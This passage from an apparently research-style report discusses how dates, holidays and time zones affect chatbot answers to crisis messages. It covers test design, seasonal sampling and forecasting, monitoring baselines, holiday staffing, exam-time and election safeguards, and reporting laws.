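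How a model gets the time also matters. In matched conversations, models caught 36.1% of violations when every message had a timestamp and 18.6% when the system prompt gave only the current time, a setup closer to how chat products work. When the conversation contained no time information, models asked for the time in only 3.7% of the cases where they should have.

The researchers kept inputs that separated the models well, which probably removed many easy ones, so these percentages do not estimate how often people get bad advice in daily life. Language models did most of the grading, and a human annotator agreed only moderately with the final labels on the main set. The comparison between models is more reliable, and Claude Opus 5's result shows that the failure is avoidable.

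### From durations to weekdays and holidays

TASC does not test weekdays, public holidays or opening hours. A model that recommends the school counsellor on 27 December may have the correct date but fail to account for the school being shut. This resembles the failure in TASC, which is a good reason to test for it.

The 62% figure does not apply here because nearly all TASC conversations state the rule, whereas a user in distress is unlikely to mention the school's holiday dates. The model has to work out the weekday or holiday, know what closes then, and apply that knowledge. It may fail at the first step. The University of Edinburgh (2025) reported that leading models could not reliably answer questions about calendar dates, though newer models may do better. However, "Christmas Day" is a much more obvious cue than 35 minutes past a fasting deadline.

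### A test with crisis prompts

Running the same crisis prompts under four conditions, with the user in the same town each time, would measure both kinds of date effect.

| Condition | Date and time given | What is likely to be closed |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday | Tuesday 8 December 2026, 11 am | Little |
| Sunday night | Sunday 13 December 2026, 11 pm | Schools, doctors' surgeries, most offices |
| Christmas Day | Friday 25 December 2026, 11 am | Schools, surgeries, many local services |
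| No date | None | Unknown |

Christmas falls on a Friday in 2026, so a weekend effect cannot explain a difference from the Tuesday. The Sunday condition changes both the day and the hour, so if its result differs, another run at 11 am on Sunday would help show which one matters.

One group of graders judges whether each answer is safe, without knowing the condition and with any mention of the date masked. A second group uses a timetable of real services, checked for those exact dates, to judge whether the suggested help is open. An answer fails if it presents a closed service as available or offers no help the user can reach at that moment. It also fails if it wrongly says an open service is closed, because a model that learned to say "everything is shut" at Christmas could stop someone from calling a 24-hour crisis line. Answers without a date pass only if their advice works on all three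 dates.

The second group should also grade the weekday answers against the Christmas timetable. Suppose 2% of those answers fail on the Tuesday, and 30% would fail if the model gave them unchanged on Christmas Day. If 20% of the answers written with the Christmas date fail, the model is adjusting to the holiday, but not enough.

**Pairing and repetitions.** Each prompt appears in every condition, so the analysis compares each prompt with itself across conditions. Suppose 6% of prompts get an unsafe answer only on Christmas Day and 3% only on the weekday. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 1,200 prompts with one answer each. Collecting five answers per prompt would reduce that to about 240 if all the disagreement came from random variation between answers, but would not help if the disagreement came from lasting differences between prompts. With an even mixture of the two,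 about 700 prompts would be enough, so 800 is a reasonable choice. That makes 16,000 answers per model across all conditions. The opening-hours effect in the example above is much larger, so about 70 prompts would be enough to detect it.

**Multiple comparisons.** The test compares safety on the weekday with safety in each of the other three conditions, and opening-hours failures on the weekday with those on Sunday and at Christmas. With five independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each needs a p-value below 1%. The sample sizes above allow for this stricter threshold. The evaluator should fix the number of answers in advance and analyse them once.

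Testing only one Christmas date could produce a false effect, as could Lynch's single December prompt. The evaluator can also run the prompts for 19 ordinary weekdays. If Christmas Day is no different from the others, it has only a one in twenty chance of producing the worst safety score of the 20.

The time at which a test is run can also affect its results. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the same version of GPT-4o one physics problem ten times every three hours for nearly three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in its average scores, and the researchers suggest server load as a possible cause. The study used only one problem, but running all the Christmas prompts on a Monday morning and all the weekday prompts on a Saturday could produce a difference unrelated to the date in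 the prompt. Running the two sets of prompts mixed together in random order prevents this, as long as the model version stays the same throughout.

If the company's servers add a date, it would spoil the no-date condition and contradict the dates in the other three. Testers can detect this by asking the model for today's date in separate conversations under each condition. Time zones can also cause the finished product to use the wrong date. At 11 pm on a Sunday in Los Angeles, a server using Coordinated Universal Time would tell the model it is Monday morning, and the model might suggest calling an office that will not open for another ten hours.

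## Sampling, monitoring and safeguards across the year

An evaluator can change the date in a prompt to test whether a model's answers depend on the date. To forecast how many bad answers the model will give in a particular month, the evaluator also needs conversations from the kinds of days and hours in that month.

### Choosing what to sample

A calendar cell is a set of times that an evaluator samples and reports separately, such as weekend nights in term time. Combining weekday or weekend, day or night, and term or school break gives eight cells, and major local holidays make a ninth. The evaluator should assign each conversation to a cell by the user's local time and school calendar.

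Splitting nine cells by three age groups and ten countries would give 270 cells, most with too few crisis conversations to measure anything. It makes sense to start with weekends and nights, where the estimated changes are large and data accumulate quickly, and to add a cell only if its results could change a decision. A service for schools needs to separate term time from breaks sooner than a worldwide chatbot does.

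Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly, giving every eligible message the same chance of selection. A uniform sample matches the period it came from but contains few messages from short holidays. In stratified sampling, the evaluator takes a set number of conversations from every cell, then weights each cell's result by its expected share of future traffic.

An easier approach would be to give personal conversations more weight in a weekday sample. This would not reproduce weekend traffic, because the requests within each category change too. Anthropic found, for example, that work requests to Claude at nights and weekends more often involve tasks from better-paid occupations.

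### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 December 2026 and wants to forecast how many bad answers it will give to crisis messages that month. Schools break up on 18 December. The example ignores the split between day and night and treats only Christmas Day as a major holiday. All the figures are invented.

| Cell | Messages | Weight (share of messages) | Crisis messages per 100,000 | Conditional failure rate | Bad answers per 100,000 messages |
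|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term weekdays (14 days) | 14.0 million | 57.4% | 50 | 2% | 1.0 |
| Term weekends (4 days) | 2.8 million | 11.5% | 70 | 2% | 1.4 |
| School break (12 days) | 7.2 million | 29.5% | 60 | 3% | 1.8 |
| Christmas Day | 0.4 million | 1.6% | 80 | 5% | 4.0 |

The forecast for the month is the weighted sum of the last column:

0.574 × 1.0 + 0.115 × 1.4 + 0.295 × 1.8 + 0.016 × 4.0 = 1.33 per 100,000 messages

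This comes to about 325 bad answers. A forecast based on November, which has 21 weekdays and nine weekend days, all during term, would be 1.09 per 100,000, which is 18% too low.

The developer can avoid choosing between a long sampling window and a recent one by using both old and recent data for the table. The developer measures the failure rates by replaying last December's crisis conversations with the new model, keeping the holiday dates in the prompts. For the crisis shares, the developer starts with this November's figure and applies last year's seasonal change. If crisis messages rose from 40 per 100,000 on term weekdays last November to 48 during the school break, the ratio is 1.2. Multiplying this November's 50 per 100,000 by 1.2 gives an estimate of 60 per 100,000 for this year's break.

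Part of that ratio may reflect steady growth rather than a holiday effect. Suppose the figure for term weekdays had reached 44 by late January. Growth would probably have brought it to about 42 by Christmas, so the holiday effect would be only 48 ÷ 42, or 1.14. If growth has stopped this year, the forecast for the break would then fall from 60 to 57.

Short holidays also provide few conversations. Suppose the developer replays all 300 crisis messages from last Christmas Day and the model fails 15 of them. The measured failure rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. A uniform sample of 3,300 crisis messages from the whole month would include only about 78 from Christmas Day, which would make that day's rate even less certain.

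Taking 1,000 messages from each of the other cells and all 300 from Christmas Day slightly increases the margin of error for the whole month's failure rate, from 0.52 to 0.58 percentage points. This is because the sample includes fewer messages from the term weekdays that make up most of the traffic.

The developer should report the failure rate for each cell as well as the total. In this example, the model fails 2.4% of December's crisis messages and would meet a limit of 2.5%, but it exceeds that limit during the break and on Christmas Day. A high failure rate in one cell is a reason to test further rather than to cancel the release, since checking nine cells makes a false alarm more likely.

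Zero failures in a cell of 300 messages is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. When Williams and colleagues compared rates, they added half a failure to each count so that a zero would not produce an infinite ratio.

### Monitoring against a seasonal baseline

Suppose a chatbot normally receives 500 crisis messages on a Tuesday and 700 on a Sunday. An alarm fixed at 600 messages would go off every Sunday, and staff would soon ignore it. It would also miss a Tuesday with 590 messages, 18% more than usual.

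A seasonal baseline compares each day with the number expected for that kind of day. For a Sunday, a simple version averages the last eight Sundays and, if the day is a holiday, adjusts the result using last year's data. The alarm goes off when the count is more than three standard deviations above the expected number. If counts varied only by chance, the limits would be about 567 on a Tuesday and 779 on a Sunday. The Tuesday with 590 messages and a Sunday with 800 would both trigger the alarm, but a normal Sunday would not. A daily check with these limits would produce a false alarm about once every two years.

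Real counts vary more than that because of news stories, outages and individuals who send many messages. If the standard deviation is twice as large, the limits rise to 634 and 859, and the busy Tuesday does not trigger an alarm. The team should therefore estimate the variation from past data, and could add another alarm for smaller rises that last several days.

The seasonal adjustment should apply to the number of crisis messages, not to the quality of the answers. If the conditional failure rate rose from 2% to 3% every Christmas, a seasonal baseline would make 3% look normal even though people were getting worse help, so the limit on that rate should stay the same all year.

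A baseline built from recent weeks can also hide a problem that worsens slowly. A 2% weekly rise would barely stand out against the last eight Sundays, but it would compound to 67% in six months. A second comparison, with the same week of the previous year, would reveal it.

These alarms can only detect problems that someone has thought to count. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and Handa, 2024) describes a tool that summarises patterns in Claude conversations while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic used it to look for unknown problems during critical periods such as launches and major world events. A developer could do the same over New Year or during exams.

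### Holiday staffing and releases

Human reviewers often want holidays off, but a developer should set holiday staffing by the expected number of crisis cases rather than by total traffic. Suppose 20 cases an hour arrive on a holiday evening and a reduced team can review 15 an hour. After six hours, 30 cases are waiting, and the next case to arrive will wait two hours for review.

A delay like this would matter more under a bill described in a California Assembly analysis. After a user credibly expressed a crisis, the bill would bar the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the expression. If too few moderators were working on New Year's Eve, the user could wait two hours for an answer, so the service would need to display a crisis line in the meantime.

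A release just before Christmas has similar risks. Fewer staff are available to notice a fault or restore the old model, and the new model's effects are hard to separate from the season's. To finish a three-week check like the one on GPT-5.4 by Christmas Eve, a developer has to release the model by 3 December.

Waiting also does harm if the new model is safer. If the model already in service had the failure rates in the worked example, it would give about 146 bad answers between 19 and 31 December. A replacement that halved those rates would prevent about 73 of them, so a holiday freeze makes more sense for new features than for safety fixes.

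One compromise is to give the new model to a random 5% of users over the holidays and keep the rest on the old one. Both groups are using the chatbot over the same period, so a difference between their failure rates would come from the model or from chance. Limiting the new model to 5% of users also limits the harm if it is worse.

### Photo restrictions during China's university entrance exam

The best-known AI safeguard tied to the calendar concerns cheating on the gaokao, the national university entrance exam that Chinese students sit each June. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), 12.9 million people registered for it in 2026.

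Concern about homework apps predates today's chatbots. 21英语网's *手机进考场* (2021) describes a candidate in Hubei province who hid a phone under scrap paper, photographed maths questions and uploaded them to an answer-search app. The candidate got no answer and lost all exam marks.

In 2025, several chatbots restricted photo recognition during exam hours. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) and *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (City News Service, 2026) describe how the restrictions differed. For *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑* (2026), 伍 and 霍 tested four of the apps with a mock exam paper outside an exam centre in Shenzhen on 7 June 2026.

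| App | Restriction in 2025 | Result of the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Refused exam questions but recognised landscapes | Refused the mock paper |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Refused test papers but kept photo recognition | Refused the mock paper |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Suspended photo recognition | Refused the mock paper |
| DeepSeek | Similar restrictions | Refused the mock paper |
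| Kimi (Moonshot) | Refused every image | Not tested |

There appear to be no published figures on whether the restrictions reduced cheating. In *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, Shan (2026) quotes the law scholar Xie Yongjiang, who argues that AI could greatly magnify even the smallest loophole in the exam's organisation. But candidates may not bring a phone into the exam room, even switched off, so the restrictions can stop only someone who has smuggled in a device and relies on one of these apps. Nanyang Technological University's *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025) argues that the 2025 shutdown was not mainly about closing real loopholes.

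The refusals mostly affected ordinary users. Candidates who followed the rules had no phone with them, so nearly all the refused requests must have come from other people, such as younger students working through practice papers. Kimi's ban on all images also affected people whose photos had nothing to do with exams. The reporters received different explanations from Doubao on two phones. The iPhone message said that the function would return after each exam session, while the Huawei message said only that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed.

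The restrictions inconvenienced users only briefly, because they applied during exam hours on a few days a year. Restricting functions in the same way would work poorly for crisis support, because someone in crisis who writes to a chatbot at Christmas needs more help.

### Information during elections

Election measures are a better model because they mostly add information. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* describes a pop-up that sent American users who asked about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. In May 2024, Anthropic added a pop-up for users in the European Union.

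For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic showed a banner when someone asked about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now includes information that Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, compiles with state and local officials. Google also emphasised direct links to official resources, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

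The published results show how often the measures operated, but not whether they helped voters. After the 2024 election, OpenAI (2024) reported that about 1 million ChatGPT answers had directed people to official voting information and that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 image requests. Neither figure shows how many people avoided a mistake about voting or how many of the refused requests were for harmless satire. A banner is only a minor inconvenience, since users can ignore it and still get an answer.

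The same design would suit a holiday safeguard. The banner would appear only when the topic of the conversation called for it, and its contents would depend on the date. Someone who mentions distress on 27 December could see the services open that day, while someone asking for a recipe would see no banner.

AI companies do not appear to have announced any mental-health safeguards timed to holidays or exam seasons. Xinhua lists psychological support among the uses of AI around the gaokao, but this is a way people already use AI, not a safeguard that a developer has added.

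### Whether safeguards should depend on the calendar

A person in crisis on an ordinary Tuesday needs the same protection as one who writes on Christmas Day. Most of the harm also occurs on ordinary days. In the worked example, Christmas Day has the highest failure rate but accounts for only 16 of December's 325 bad answers, while term weekdays account for 140. These are strong reasons not to weaken protection on ordinary days or limit strict safeguards to December. Operators can still use the calendar to schedule reviewers and check opening hours, since both help provide the same protection every day.

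Holiday messages could also spread the false belief that suicides peak at Christmas, for example by telling every user that this is a dangerous time of year. Developers can avoid this by showing support information only to people who mention distress, and by giving opening hours without any claim about seasonal risk.

If a developer can make only one improvement, lowering the conditional failure rate all year may do more good than lowering it only for the break and Christmas Day. Reducing every failure rate in the worked example by a quarter would prevent about 81 bad answers in December alone. Reducing the rates for the break and Christmas Day to the term-time rate of 2% would prevent about 53, and would not help on term weekdays.

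In practice, a developer has to find the causes of failures before fixing them. Training a model on weekday conversations can leave gaps in its advice for holidays. Testing each calendar period separately can reveal these gaps, and the fix may be as simple as giving the model an accurate list of open services.

Safeguards that depend on the date can also create new failures. A holiday list may omit a region, or a temporary rule may stay in force too long. These risks are a reason to prefer a few simple measures, such as correct opening hours and enough reviewers, to a model that changes its manner with the season.

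### Who could supply the missing data

Developers already hold the conversations needed to measure how crisis messages change across the year. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot that let outsiders study such data, with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The groups chose their own questions, Claude answered these for each conversation, and the groups received only categories and totals.

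Anthropic could review the findings only for accuracy, privacy, confidential business information and information that might help people misuse Claude. The researchers are free to publish results that embarrass the company. This independence would be valuable in a study of crisis conversations, because a developer has an interest in the results.

The pilot cannot show a seasonal pattern. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each group's sample of about 250,000 conversations came from a fixed period in April and May 2026. A seasonal study would need to ask the same questions about a new sample every month. Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy analysis if it supported research over time. Separate monthly samples would probably carry less privacy risk than following the same accounts.

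Such a study would face other limits. If one conversation in 2,000 involved a crisis, comparing two samples of 250,000 conversations could reliably detect a rise of about 40%, but not one of 10%. Anthropic also removes categories with too few users or conversations and plans to raise the minimum substantially, which could remove crisis conversations from the results. A single run of the pilot was slow and expensive.

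The wording of a question can also distort the results. Anthropic warns that forcing Claude to name a problem in every conversation will exaggerate how common problems are. A question about distress should therefore include "no sign of distress" among the possible answers. Researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

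Reporting laws could cover companies that do not volunteer data. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The state's Office of Suicide Prevention must then post data from the reports on its website (Health Law Advisor, *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*).

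A yearly total would hide monthly peaks. An operator that issued 10,000 referrals every month would report 120,000, and so would one that issued 12,000 in December, 8,000 in June and 10,000 in every other month. Even if referrals doubled in December, the yearly total would rise by only 8%, which could just as easily come from user growth.

Referral counts are also an imperfect measure of distress, because a more sensitive detector would raise them even if users had not changed. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts, but that number also depends on the detector. The draft also required regular independent audits, which could have checked how the detector worked.

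Monthly referral counts would be much more useful if operators also reported how many users or messages they had each month and when they changed the detector. This should take little extra work, since operators already need dated records to produce a calendar-year total.
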